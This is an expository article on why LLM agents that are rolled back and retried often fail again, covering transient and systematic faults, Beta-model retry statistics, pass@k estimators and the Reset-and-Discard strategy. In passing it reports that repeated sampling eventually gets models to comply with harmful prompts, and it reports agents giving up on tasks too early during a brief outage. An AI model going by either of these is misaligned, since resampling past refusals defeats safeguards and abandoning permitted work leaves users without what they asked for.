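# Why retries after rollback fail again, and how far resampling can help AI agents

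## What does it mean to roll an agent back and retry?

A language-model agent is a program that carries out a task by having a large language model choose each action in turn. The model only produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, performs the actions specified in that text, such as running commands, opening web pages or filling in forms, and passes the results back to the model. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as the model plus the harness. Such agents repair software, process expense claims and search the web, and a long task may take hundreds of actions.

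The more actions a task needs, the more likely one of them is to go wrong. Rolling an agent back and retrying means restoring everything to its state before the mistake and letting the agent try again, much as databases have done for decades. This helps only if the second try can turn out differently. For many failures there is little or no chance of that, because whatever caused the failure is still there after the rollback.

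### Steps, checkpoints and rollback

An agent works in steps. At each step, the model reads its context, which is the text of the user's instructions, the model's earlier messages and whatever the tools have returned so far. The model then writes a response, which often includes a tool call (a request in a fixed format, such as "read this file", with the file's name as an argument). The tool call acts on the environment, which is the files, databases and outside services the agent can reach, and the result joins the context for the next step.

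*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which presents a rollback system for agents, puts this in symbols. At step $t$, the model draws a decision $u_t$ from a probability distribution $\pi(c_t)$ that depends on the context $c_t$. The environment moves from state $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ and returns an observation $o_{t+1}$, and the harness adds the decision and the observation to the context to make $c_{t+1}$. An error can therefore persist both in the context, where the model rereads a wrong conclusion at later steps, and in the environment, where a deleted file stays deleted.

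A checkpoint is a saved copy of the environment, the agent's context, or both. Zhuang and colleagues save both, as the pair $(c_t, s_t)$, before each model decision. Rollback restores a checkpoint after a failure, undoing what happened since it was saved. An attempt is one run of the agent at a step or task, from a given starting state to an outcome. The verifier judges whether that outcome is a success or a failure, and can be a set of tests, a proof checker, a second model, or a person. Rollback is now a common product feature. *ACRFence* (2026) lists LangGraph and Google ADK, two frameworks for building agents, and the coding assistants Cursor and Claude Code among the tools that let an operator rewind an agent and retry.

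A rollback restores only what was saved. Zhuang and colleagues' system restores the files in the agent's working folder, but it cannot undo a network request or a call to an outside service. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) gives the standard bad case, in which a payment goes through but the confirmation is lost, so a retry pays a second time.

### Why two attempts from the same state differ

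A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software that runs it picks one at random according to those probabilities. The chosen token is added to the text and affects the probabilities for the token after it. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely one, so two runs from the same state should be identical.

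In practice, an agent's results can vary from run to run even at temperature 0. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found this in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, after collecting 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with automated tests. Rounding errors depend on the hardware and on how the server groups its requests, and a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. Lowering the temperature only delays the point where two runs diverge. For the model DeepSWE-preview, the median first difference between two runs came at token 5 at temperature 1.0 and at token 56 at temperature 0.

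In two runs from the same experiments, a single differing token led to opposite outcomes. The model Qwen3-32B had to add a method to a class called Paginator in the web framework Django. Both runs were at temperature 0, and their first 93 tokens were identical. At the 94th, one continued with "search for the Paginator class" and the other with "check the Django source code". In the first run, the model then looked in a single file, put the method in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second, it searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

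Different wording does not guarantee a different result. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on office software, had several models do the same expense-reimbursement task three times each. A Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another, while Doubao scored 0.10 every time, which the study takes as a sign of a deterministic failure. Three runs are weak evidence for that, because a model that does well one time in five would still do badly three times in a row about half the time. Still, rerunning the Qwen model looks worthwhile, while rerunning Doubao looks like a waste of money.

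### Four responses to a failure

The simplest response is for the agent to carry on from where it is, using the error message to try to repair the problem. This keeps the work it got right, along with any damage it has done. In one of Zhuang and colleagues' tasks, the agent ran a catalogue generator with a wrong setting, and the generator overwrote six deliberately malformed image files that the agent was supposed to preserve. The agent later made new malformed files, but their contents did not match the originals, and the run failed with nine of its ten requirements met. An agent that carries on can also get stuck in a loop. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) counted 33 user reports of agents that repeated the same or an equivalent action until they hit a limit or the user stepped in, filling their context with useless text.

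A blind retry restores a checkpoint and runs the same agent again, changing only the random sampling. In the notation above, the new decision at checkpoint $k$ comes from the same distribution $\pi(c_k)$ as the old one. Each retry therefore has the same chance of making the right decision as the first attempt did, whether that chance is one in two or one in a hundred.

Adding information to a retry changes the distribution the agent samples from. Zhuang and colleagues' system restores the old context, then inserts a note the agent wrote before the rollback about what it tried and what went wrong. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives the agent a similar rollback tool. The agent states why it is giving up on its current path and returns to an earlier state with a lesson attached.

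A fresh restart returns the agent to the start of the task with no memory of earlier attempts. This discards good work along with bad, but it also removes every early mistake the agent made. Zhuang and colleagues also tested restarting from the initial state while keeping notes on previous attempts. Neither kind of restart removes a fault that existed before the agent began, such as an ambiguous instruction or a broken tool.

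### Bohrbugs and Heisenbugs

A failure is transient if a blind retry would probably avoid it, and systematic if its cause remains after the rollback, so that a blind retry would probably fail too. Engineers argued about which kind is more common long before language-model agents existed.

In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, Jim Gray (1985) analysed outages at customers of Tandem Computers, a maker of fault-tolerant machines. Software accounted for a quarter of them. Gray guessed that Tandem's four million lines of code still held several thousand bugs. To explain why these caused so few outages, he argued that testing and months of use remove the bugs that occur every time. He called those Bohrbugs, because they are solid like the atom in Bohr's model. The bugs that remain are mostly Heisenbugs, which disappear when someone tries to observe them. Examples include a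 counter that overflows, a lost signal, or two processes that happen to collide. If the program is reset and the operation repeated, it will usually work, because the surroundings have changed slightly.

Gray had one experiment to support this. Tandem's print spooler ran as pairs of processes; when one detected a fault, it stopped and its partner retried the operation. In the error logs of several dozen systems, the partner also failed in only one case out of 132. For the clean-up, Gray relied on transactions, groups of operations that the system can undo as a whole, which is a form of rollback. He also saw that running an exact copy doesn't protect against programming bugs. Two processors that execute the same instructions in lockstep can survive a hardware failure, but any bug affects both in the same way.

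Fifteen years later, Chandra and Chen (2000), in *Whither Generic Recovery from Application Faults?*, tested Gray's conjecture on three open-source programs: the web server Apache, the desktop environment GNOME and the database MySQL. They searched bug reports and mailing lists for serious faults in released versions and found 139 distinct bugs. They then checked whether each one depended on anything outside the program.

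| Class of fault | Example | Apache | GNOME | MySQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the environment | A very long web address crashes the server | 36 | 39 | 38 |
| Dependent on a condition that persists | The disk is full | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Dependent on a condition that passes | Two events collide in time | 7 | 3 | 2 |

Only the bugs in the bottom row suit a generic retry, which uses no knowledge of the particular program. They make up 12 of the 139 bugs, or between 5% and 14% depending on the program. To survive the rest, a system would need knowledge of the application or a different program, as when engineers run several independently written versions side by side.

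The gap between Gray's 131 in 132 and this 9% is smaller than it looks. Gray counted faults as they occurred in one well-tested component, whereas Chandra and Chen counted distinct reported bugs, and they concede that users may not report crashes they cannot reproduce. The two studies also differ in what they count as a retry. Chandra and Chen assume that recovery restores the program's entire state and then repeats the same request. A program that has used up its file handles therefore still has none free after recovery, and fails again. In an earlier study that they discuss, Lee and Iyer (1993) found that Tandem's process pairs recovered from 82% of software faults. Many of those recoveries worked because the retry was not exact, since the backup started from a different state or never repeated the request that caused the failure. When Chandra and Chen excluded such cases, along with bugs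 in the recovery mechanism itself, the figure fell to 29%.

A follow-up study by Lowell, Chandra and Chen (2000), *Exploring Failure Transparency and the Limits of Generic Recovery*, had even worse results. Recovery without the application's help was impossible for more than 90% of application faults, but for only 3–15% of operating system faults.

### The same division in agents

Retrying an ordinary program can succeed only if something outside the program has changed. Retrying an agent can also succeed because the model may sample a different decision. An agent's failure may therefore be transient because a service was briefly down or because the model happened to sample a bad decision. It may be systematic because a service is permanently down or because the model nearly always samples the same wrong decision.

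Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the case of the failing service in *Knowing When to Stop*. They gave a coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-30B 102 repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified and injected faults into its sandbox, the isolated container where it runs commands. In the transient version, the sandbox refused two calls with a connection error, then worked again. In the persistent version, called "late sandbox loss", it stopped responding permanently after the agent had written a change to the source code. Both versions gave the same error message, so the agent could not tell from a single failure which one it faced.

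For half of the runs, the researchers added an automatic retry to the harness. When a call failed with a connection error or an input/output error from the version-control program Git, the harness made up to two more attempts, after waits of one and two seconds. It repeated only a short list of harmless queries. For anything else, such as an edit, it sent a simple availability check instead, because repeating an edit that had already gone through could do harm. The agent saw the results and decided how to continue.

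The retry fired in all 102 runs with the transient sandbox fault, and the sandbox recovered every time. The design guaranteed this, because the fault lasts two calls and the rule allows three. Chen and colleagues note that three attempts may not be enough for longer faults. The rule also gained nothing on this fault, since without it the agent tried again by itself and recovered in all 102 runs. The retry cleared all 15 of the one-off Git failures that triggered it. The result under late sandbox loss is more informative: the retry fired in 101 runs and used both extra attempts in every one, which took steps and time but recovered nothing.

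Mistaking a transient failure for a lasting one is also harmful, because the agent may give up too early. In the main experiment by Chen and colleagues, which tested eight models, agents could hand a blocked task over to a human. In ten of the 816 runs with the brief sandbox fault, they did so without writing a repair, although the sandbox would have responded to the third call.

Outages are the easy case because the cause is outside the agent and anyone can check whether it has gone. Wang and colleagues used a language model to judge, from the logs, where errors entered in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. It judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, it placed the fault in a plan or policy that a restored agent would follow again. Nobody reran the agents, and with a sampled model some of the 56 might have gone better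 the second time. Still, the proportion is closer to Chandra and Chen's picture than to Gray's.

### A 50-step example

Suppose an agent has to prepare a company's monthly supply order, which takes 50 steps. It opens each department's requests, looks up the items in a catalogue, enters the quantities in a form and submits it. The harness saves a checkpoint before every step.

The model sometimes garbles a tool call. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* describes a real case in which an agent called a tool for asking a coworker a question but didn't specify the coworker, so the tool crashed with a cryptic message. If such errors are rare accidents of sampling in the supplies task, the failure is transient, and an agent that goes back one step and samples again will almost certainly write a complete call.

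The other mistake involves a line in the instructions that gives quantities in boxes. The agent sometimes reads these as quantities of single items and orders 12 pens where the department wanted 12 boxes. This failure is systematic because the same model reads the same line after a rollback. If the wording caused the mistake the first time, it will probably do so again, even if the agent restarts the whole task. If the harness detects only that a step failed, it cannot distinguish between the two mistakes, so the odds that a retry succeeds depend on how often each occurs and on what the first failure reveals about the cause.

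## How likely is a retry to succeed after a failure?

An agent that gets nine steps out of ten right usually succeeds on fewer than nine retries out of ten, because a step it has just failed is more likely than average to be one it often fails. The more the steps differ in difficulty, the larger the gap between its overall success rate and its success rate on retries.

### One failure, one retry

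Each checkpoint has a success rate $p$, the share of attempts that would succeed if the agent ran from it many times. A checkpoint before a routine catalogue search might have $p = 0.99$, and one before a misleading instruction might have $p = 0.05$. A single attempt is not enough to determine $p$. The average of $p$ over all the checkpoints an agent passes is $s$, which is also the overall success rate of first attempts. We assume that once $p$ is fixed, the attempts are independent, like tosses of one biased coin.

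This last assumption requires less than it seems to. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, justify it with a theorem by Bruno de Finetti. If the order of the attempts carries no information, and the attempts could in principle continue forever, their outcomes behave exactly like tosses of a coin whose bias is itself random. The assumption fails if one attempt affects the next, for instance through a file that the rollback does not remove. It also fails if timing matters, since a retry one second after an outage began will probably hit the same outage.

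At a checkpoint with success rate $p$, the chance that the first attempt fails and the retry succeeds is $(1-p)p$. The average of this over all checkpoints, using $E[p^2] = s^2 + \mathrm{Var}(p)$, is

$$E[p(1-p)] = s(1-s) - \mathrm{Var}(p).$$

First attempts fail with probability $1-s$. Dividing by this gives the chance that a retry succeeds, given that the first attempt failed:

$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{one failure}) = s - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{1-s} = s(1-\rho), \qquad \rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{s(1-s)}.$$

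Statisticians call $\rho$ the intraclass correlation. Here it measures the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts at the same checkpoint. If every checkpoint has the same $p$, then $\rho = 0$ and a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt. If the agent always succeeds at some checkpoints and always fails at the others, then $\rho = 1$ and a blind retry after a failure always fails.

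If an agent makes one attempt at each of 1,000 checkpoints, 500 easy ($p = 0.9$) and 500 hard ($p = 0.1$), half of the attempts succeed. Of the 500 failures, 450 are at hard checkpoints and 50 at easy ones. Retrying each failure once succeeds at 45 checkpoints of each kind, 90 in total, so 18% of retries succeed, compared with 50% of first attempts. The formula gives the same result: the variance is 0.16, $\rho$ is 0.64, and $0.5 \times 0.36 = 0.18$. The agent is no worse at any checkpoint than before, but the checkpoints where it failed are more likely to be hard ones.

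### The 50-step order

The supplies task from the previous section has both garbled tool calls, which are accidents of sampling, and a misread instruction about boxes. Suppose that at 1.2% of steps the agent always fails because the instruction misleads it every time. At the other 98.8% it fails 0.81% of the time. The overall failure rate is then

$$0.012 + 0.988 \times 0.0081 = 0.020,$$

or one step in 50. Suppose also that the verifier is perfect, so that it catches every failure and never rejects a correct step. The steps are independent of one another, which means that a hopeless step is no more likely to follow another hopeless step than to follow any other. The order succeeds only if all 50 steps end up right.

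| Policy | Chance that a step stays wrong | Chance that all 50 steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| No retry | 0.012 + 0.988 × 0.0081 = 2.00% | 36.4% |
| One retry | 0.012 + 0.988 × 0.0081² = 1.21% | 54.5% |
| Unlimited retries | 1.20% | 54.7% |
| One retry, if all steps had the same failure rate | 0.02² = 0.04% | 98.0% |

Each figure in the last column is $(1-q)^{50}$, where $q$ is the chance that a step stays wrong. The bottom row uses only the average failure rate. *Grounded Scaling* (2026), which argues that agents need predictable environments, uses the same formula for an agent that retries. With $r$ attempts at each of $k$ steps and a success rate of $\delta$ per attempt, the whole chain succeeds with probability $[1-(1-\delta)^r]^k$. In the supplies task, this formula badly overstates the benefit of retrying because it treats every failure as independent of earlier ones.

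Out of 10,000 steps, 200 fail at the first attempt. Of these, 120 are hopeless, meaning the agent cannot succeed at them, and a retry succeeds on 79 of the other 80, so just under 40% of retries work. In the formula, $s$ is 0.98, $\rho$ is 0.595 and $s(1-\rho)$ is 0.397. If the retry also fails, the probability that the step is hopeless is 99.5%, and another retry would succeed about once in 190 cases. Unlimited retries therefore raise the share of orders completed by only 0.2 percentage points over a single retry. The 45% of orders that still fail each contain at least one hopeless step.

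One can also calculate a lower bound on the chance of success without assuming that steps are independent. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) analyses a procedure that generates up to $R$ candidates for each step, keeps the first one that passes the check, and ends the task if none does. If the check never passes a wrong result, each step succeeds with probability at least $1 - r^R$, where $r$ is an upper limit on the chance that a candidate fails the check at any state the agent may reach. Multiplying these probabilities across steps gives a lower bound for the whole task. In the supplies task, some steps always fail, so $r$ is 1 and the bound is zero.

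Unlimited retries on one step may also do harm if all steps share a retry budget. *Grounded Scaling* points out that when a fixed number of retries covers the whole task, fewer are available per step as the task gets longer. A single step that cannot succeed can use up the budget, leaving no retries for a garbled call ten steps later.

### Many failures in a row

The same reasoning applies after any number of failures. A checkpoint with success rate $p$ is still unsolved after $k$ attempts with probability $(1-p)^k$. Checkpoints with high $p$ are usually solved early, so those still unsolved are harder on average as $k$ grows.

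Putting numbers on this takes a distribution for $p$. The usual choice is the Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A small $\alpha$ puts many checkpoints near $p = 0$, and a small $\beta$ puts many near $p = 1$. The mean is $s = \alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and Bay and Yearick give the intraclass correlation as $\rho = 1/(\alpha+\beta+1)$. The density is proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$. Multiplying it by $(1-p)^k$, to account for $k$ failures, just turns $\beta$ into $\beta + k$. The next attempt therefore succeeds with probability

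$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta+k},$$

a result that Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, use to describe what is left of a pool of problems after $k$ rounds of attempts. For $k = 1$ it equals $s(1-\rho)$.

In the simplest case, $\alpha = \beta = 1$, every value of $p$ is equally common and a first attempt succeeds half the time. The chance that the next attempt succeeds falls to 1/3 after one failure, 1/4 after two, and 1/11 after nine. The share of checkpoints still unsolved after $k$ attempts is $1/(k+1)$, which is 10% after nine attempts and 1% after 99. If every checkpoint had $p = 0.5$, only 0.2% would be unsolved after nine attempts, and practically none after 99.

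For a general Beta distribution, the unsolved share after a large number of attempts $k$ is approximately a constant times $k^{-\alpha}$, which falls far more slowly than the exponential $(1-s)^k$. Halving this share takes $2^{1/\alpha}$ times as many attempts. Meir and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ at 0.34 for a small Llama model on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, so each halving would take about eight times as many attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, which consists of real software issues, they estimated 0.12 for an older coding agent, so each halving would take over 300 times as many attempts.

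Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained this pattern in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* Earlier experiments on mathematics problems, and on attempts to get models to answer harmful requests, had found that the average failure rate falls as a power of the number of attempts. (Strictly, they plotted the negative logarithm of the success rate, which is nearly the same when failures are rare.) This was surprising because independent attempts at any one problem should make its failure rate fall exponentially. Schaeffer and colleagues checked the individual problems and found that it does. The power law appears only in the average, because a few problems with tiny success rates account for nearly all the remaining failures. They also proved that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent $b$ arises exactly when the density of $p$ near zero is proportional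 to $p^{b-1}$. Easier problems don't affect this result because practically every problem with $p$ above 0.01 has been solved after 1,000 attempts.

Llama 3 8B Instruct was an exception in their data. It complied with every harmful prompt at least once within the sampling budget, so it had no cluster of very hard prompts, and the attack failure rate fell faster than any power law.

### Steps that no retry can fix

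A Beta distribution puts no checkpoint at exactly $p = 0$, so enough retries would eventually solve everything. A real agent may lack a password, or a tool may be permanently broken, and then no amount of resampling helps. If a share $\pi_0$ of checkpoints is impossible, the solved share can never exceed $1-\pi_0$, as Bay and Yearick prove. Let $u_k$ be the share of the solvable checkpoints that are still unsolved after $k$ attempts. The chance that a given unsolved checkpoint is impossible is

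$$\frac{\pi_0}{\pi_0 + (1-\pi_0)\,u_k},$$

which approaches 1 as $k$ grows. In the supplies task it jumps from 1.2% before the first attempt to 60% after one failure and 99.5% after two.

Repeated failure can't prove that $p$ is zero, since a task with $p = 0.0003$ has a 5% chance of failing 10,000 times in a row. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, reanalysed public data in which Llama 3 70B had tried each of 140 competitive programming tasks 10,000 times. It never solved 87 of them. The expected share of tasks unsolved after 1,000 attempts is 71% if $p$ is set to zero for those 87 and 68% if each is given a very small chance of success. This difference doesn't matter for an agent limited to three retries.

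### Estimating the curve from a few runs

In principle, someone who has run an agent a few times on many tasks can estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and then predict how further retries would go. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. They predict pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds.

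Researchers had commonly plotted the results for small $k$ on logarithmic axes, fitted a straight line and extended it. Kazdan and colleagues object that the points all come from the same runs, so they are not independent, and that some are much noisier than others. They add that a power law holds only for large $k$, if at all, so a line fitted to small $k$ may have the wrong slope. In their tests, the extended line often predicted success rates above 100%.

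Their own method chooses the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the observed numbers of successes and attempts on each task most likely, then calculates pass@k from the fitted distribution. It also uses most of the sampling budget on the hardest tasks, because telling a task with $p = 0.25$ from one with $p = 0.75$ helps little in predicting what happens after hundreds of attempts. Each new attempt goes to the task with the fewest successes so far or, if tasks are tied, the one with the fewest attempts. They compared each method's predictions with results from 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems in programming, mathematics and harmful requests. Their method's predictions were the closest across the models and datasets tested.

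However, the prediction's accuracy depends on the assumption that $p$ follows a Beta distribution. Singh and Singh prove that $n$ runs per task cannot, in general, determine pass@k for any $k$ above $n$, even with an unlimited number of tasks. With 64 runs per task, a flat distribution of $p$ gives exactly the same counts as a certain distribution concentrated on a few values. But the failure rate falls as $1/(k+1)$ under the flat distribution and eventually falls exponentially under the other. In practice, with 16 runs per task, the counts alone left the failure rate at 1,000 attempts uncertain by a factor of 1.5 to more than 2,600, depending on the model and benchmark.

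One dataset contains 127 school mathematics problems. The model solved one problem 13 times in 10,000 attempts and each of the others more than a fifth of the time. A smooth Beta curve fits a single outlier like this poorly, and under one statistical convention it understated the remaining failures at least 85-fold. Agents have small retry budgets, so measuring their success directly takes fairly little compute. Someone who wants to know what three attempts achieve can run every task three times and count the tasks solved at least once.

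### Why shared causes hurt retries but help long runs

Differences in $p$ make it less likely that at least one of several attempts succeeds. They also make it more likely that all of them succeed, a probability that agent researchers write as pass^k. Both effects follow from Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex (upward-curving) function is at least as large as the function of the average. For $k \geq 2$, both $(1-p)^k$ and $p^k$ are convex, so

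$$E[(1-p)^k] \geq (1-s)^k \qquad \text{and} \qquad E[p^k] \geq s^k.$$

The left-hand formula is for the chance that all $k$ attempts fail, and the right-hand one is for the chance that they all succeed. Both chances are higher than they would be if every checkpoint had the average success rate. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves this for any hidden condition that the attempts share, such as a common prompt template or the difficulty of the task. With two attempts, each chance is higher by exactly $\mathrm{Var}(p)$. For the 1,000 easy and hard checkpoints above, the chance of at least one success in two attempts is 59% instead of 75%, and the chance of two successes is 41% instead of 25%.

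The steps of a single run are in the position of attempts that must all succeed. A cause that several steps share should therefore raise the chance of a flawless run, compared with independent steps that fail at the same average rate. *Grounded Scaling* notes that this can happen when failures cluster in bad sessions. But Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, state the opposite: they argue that correlated errors make long tasks fail more often than independent errors would. Their appendix gives the bound

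$$P(\text{all } T \text{ steps succeed}) \leq \exp\left(-\epsilon T - \tfrac{1}{2}\rho\epsilon^2\,T(T-1)\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the chance that a step fails and $\rho\epsilon^2$ is the covariance between the failures of any two steps (so this $\rho$ is not the intraclass correlation).

Two steps are enough to test it. The chance that both succeed is

$$1 - 2\epsilon + P(\text{both fail}) = (1-\epsilon)^2 + \mathrm{Cov},$$

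so positive covariance adds to the chance of success. Suppose that each step fails 10% of the time and that the two always fail together. Both then succeed 90% of the time, against 81% if they were independent. The covariance is 0.09, and the bound allows no more than 75%. The bound is therefore wrong, and *Measuring the Unmeasurable* has the direction right.

Khanal and colleagues correctly show that correlation increases the variance of the number of failed steps, but midway through the derivation they mistakenly conclude that flawless runs must be rarer. If the average number of failures stays the same, the variance can also increase because more runs have many failures and more have none. In their discussion, they also put the failure probability of a long task on the order of $\epsilon e^{\rho T}$ or more, which exceeds 1 once $T$ is large enough.

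With three or more steps, one can construct cases where every pair has positive covariance but flawless runs are slightly less common than they would be if the steps were independent. Jensen's inequality rules this out when the correlation comes from a shared hidden condition. Khanal and colleagues propose that a confused agent tends to stay confused. That doesn't make the bound valid either, because if one uncorrected mistake is enough to fail the task, further mistakes make no difference.

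They also ran ten open models on 396 tasks of different lengths, and found that some did worse on long tasks than independent errors would predict. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of short tasks. If a long task were equivalent to four short ones, the model would be expected to solve $0.758^4$, or 33%, of long tasks, but it solved 22%. However, eight of the ten models did better than this calculation predicts. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, for example, solved 63% of long tasks, compared with a predicted 30%. This is weak evidence in either direction, because a long task is not really four short ones. Where a model does fall short, a simpler explanation is that the individual steps of long tasks are harder.

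For the supplies task, whether the hopeless steps are scattered or clustered matters more than any retry policy. In the table above, they are scattered at random, so 45% of orders contain at least one. Suppose instead that every step is hopeless in 1.2% of orders and the rest contain no hopeless steps. The average step still fails 2% of the time, and a retry still succeeds after 39.7% of failures, but 65.8% of orders succeed without any retry and 98.5% succeed with one. Predicting how often whole tasks succeed therefore requires knowing whether the hopeless steps cluster, as well as the step-level failure rate and $\rho$.

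### When to give up

Suppose that getting a step right is worth $V$ and an attempt costs $c$. Another attempt is worth making as long as its chance of success is greater than $c/V$. Since that chance can only fall as failures accumulate, an agent that reaches the point where one more attempt isn't worthwhile can stop for good. Under the Beta model, this happens once the number of failures $k$ reaches

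$$k \geq \frac{\alpha V}{c} - (\alpha + \beta).$$

With $\alpha = \beta = 1$ and a step worth 20 attempts, the agent should stop after 18 failures. In the supplies task, one retry is worthwhile if the step is worth more than about two and a half attempts, but a second is worthwhile only if the step is worth more than about 190 attempts. If every checkpoint had the same known $p$, the agent should either not try at all or keep trying until it succeeds.

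An attempt also takes time and money that could have gone to another task. A first attempt at an untried task succeeds with probability $s$, while a retry after a failure succeeds with probability $s(1-\rho)$, so the untried task is the better choice whenever $\rho$ is above zero.

Meir and colleagues turned this into a method called Reset-and-Discard, published in January 2026. It puts all problems in a queue and makes one attempt at the problem in front, which leaves the queue if solved and goes to the back if not. This continues until the budget runs out or no problems remain. The method does not need to know in advance which problems are easy, because the easy ones leave the queue in the early rounds.

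Meir and colleagues compared moving on after each failure with solving to completion, in which a system retries each problem until it succeeds. Suppose $p$, the chance that an attempt at a given problem succeeds, is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The first attempt then solves half of all problems, but solving to completion still takes an infinite number of attempts per problem on average, because a few problems have a tiny $p$. Moving on after each failure takes an average of two attempts per solved problem, as long as the supply of new problems lasts. Meir and colleagues proved that moving on after one attempt beats moving on after any other fixed number, whatever the distribution of difficulty. They extended the proof to verifiers that make mistakes, provided the false-positive and false-negative rates add up to less than one.

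The savings were measured by recording many attempts at every problem, then replaying the records in random order under both policies. On 1,319 school math problems, with a budget averaging one attempt per problem, a small Llama model solved 81% under Reset-and-Discard and 34% under solving to completion. With a budget averaging three attempts per problem, it solved 99% and 98%, so the benefit depends on a tight budget.

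The savings were largest on SWE-bench Lite, where each attempt is expensive because the agent works through an issue from start to finish, in about ten steps on average. In the records, an agent built on the 2024 model DeepSeek-Coder-V2 attempted each of 266 issues 250 times and succeeded in 14.4% of runs. Reset-and-Discard took 95 attempts on average to solve 5% of the issues, while solving to completion took 3,340. To solve 25% of the issues, the two methods took 922 and 16,165 attempts. Across the range tested, Reset-and-Discard needed 17 to 36 times fewer attempts and cost 18 to 38 times less.

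These results also allow a rough check of the Beta model. A success rate of 14.4% and $\alpha = 0.12$ imply $\beta \approx 0.71$. The chance of success should then fall to 6.5% after one failure and 4.2% after two. Reset-and-Discard should need about 494 attempts to solve a fifth of the issues, and it needed 536 in the replayed data.

The comparison overstates the method's benefit, because few real systems would run an agent 250 times on one issue. With the same Beta distribution and an endless supply of issues, a system that gave up on each issue after three attempts would need about 11.4 attempts per solved issue, while Reset-and-Discard would need about 6.9. That 40% reduction is useful, but far smaller than a factor of 17.

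Reset-and-Discard suits a company with a thousand open software issues better than a user who needs one particular task done. In the supplies task, the agent could set aside a department's request that went wrong and enter the others first, if they don't depend on it. But it cannot submit the order until every quantity is right. When it returns to the failed request, a blind retry has the same chance of success as before, unless the failure was caused by an outage that has since ended.

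## What do pass@k and pass^k say about repeated failure?

Few benchmarks report how often a retry succeeds after a failure, but many now report pass@k or pass^k. Simple arithmetic on either gives the chance that a retry will succeed.

### Definitions and estimators

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all $k$ succeed. For a task with success rate $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$ and pass^k is $p^k$. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks. When $k$ is 1, both metrics equal the success rate.

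Pass@k comes from research on code generation, where a programmer can test several candidate programs and keep one that works. Kulal and colleagues used it in 2019, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Mark Chen, Jerry Tworek and colleagues, 2021) presented the estimator that most researchers now use. Shunyu Yao, Noah Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents that change bookings and issue refunds. An agent gets only one attempt at a customer's refund request, so an airline needs an agent that succeeds every time.

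Since $p$ is unknown, researchers estimate both measures from $n$ runs of each task. If $c$ of the runs succeed, the unbiased estimates for that task are

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ of the $n$ runs. The left-hand formula gives the share of these choices that include at least one success, and the right-hand one gives the share that include only successes. Neither works for $k$ above $n$.

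A simpler method is to substitute $c/n$ for $p$, but this can give a very different answer. Suppose an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. The unbiased estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%, because only one of the 45 ways to choose eight runs avoids both failures. The simpler method gives $0.8^8$, or 16.8%.

For this one task, 16.8% may well be closer to the truth, but the simpler method gives too high an answer on average. If $p$ really is 0.8, pass^8 is 16.8%. Ten runs will sometimes produce nine or ten successes by luck, and sometimes seven or fewer. The simpler method's estimates average 28.7% over all possible results, because lucky results raise the estimate more than unlucky ones lower it. The unbiased estimate is 100% for ten successes, 20% for nine, 2.2% for eight and zero for fewer, which averages to exactly 16.8%. The unbiased estimate is very noisy for a single task, but the noise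 largely cancels over hundreds of tasks, while the bias of the simpler method does not. For pass@k, the simpler method gives too low an answer on average.

### Reading the chance of a successful retry off a curve

After $k$ attempts, a share $1-\text{pass@}k$ of tasks is still unsolved. One more attempt raises the solved share to pass@(k+1), so the chance that it succeeds after $k$ failures is

$$\frac{\text{pass@}(k+1) - \text{pass@}k}{1 - \text{pass@}k}.$$

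In the earlier example with 500 easy and 500 hard checkpoints, pass@1 is 50%, pass@2 is 59% and pass@3 is 63.5%. The first retry therefore succeeds in 18% (9/50) of the cases where the first attempt failed, and the second retry succeeds in 11% (4.5/41) of the cases where both earlier attempts failed.

The same formula works for several retries. Bjarnason and colleagues report a pass@1 of 34.4% and a pass@5 of 52.9% for the coding model DeepSWE-preview on one of their two harnesses. Up to four retries would therefore recover 28% of first failures (18.5/65.6). If the attempts were independent and every task equally hard, they would recover 81%. For the stronger model Devstral-2, on the other harness, pass@1 is 63.5% and pass@5 is 76.2%. Up to four retries would recover 35% of its first failures, compared with 98% under the same assumptions.

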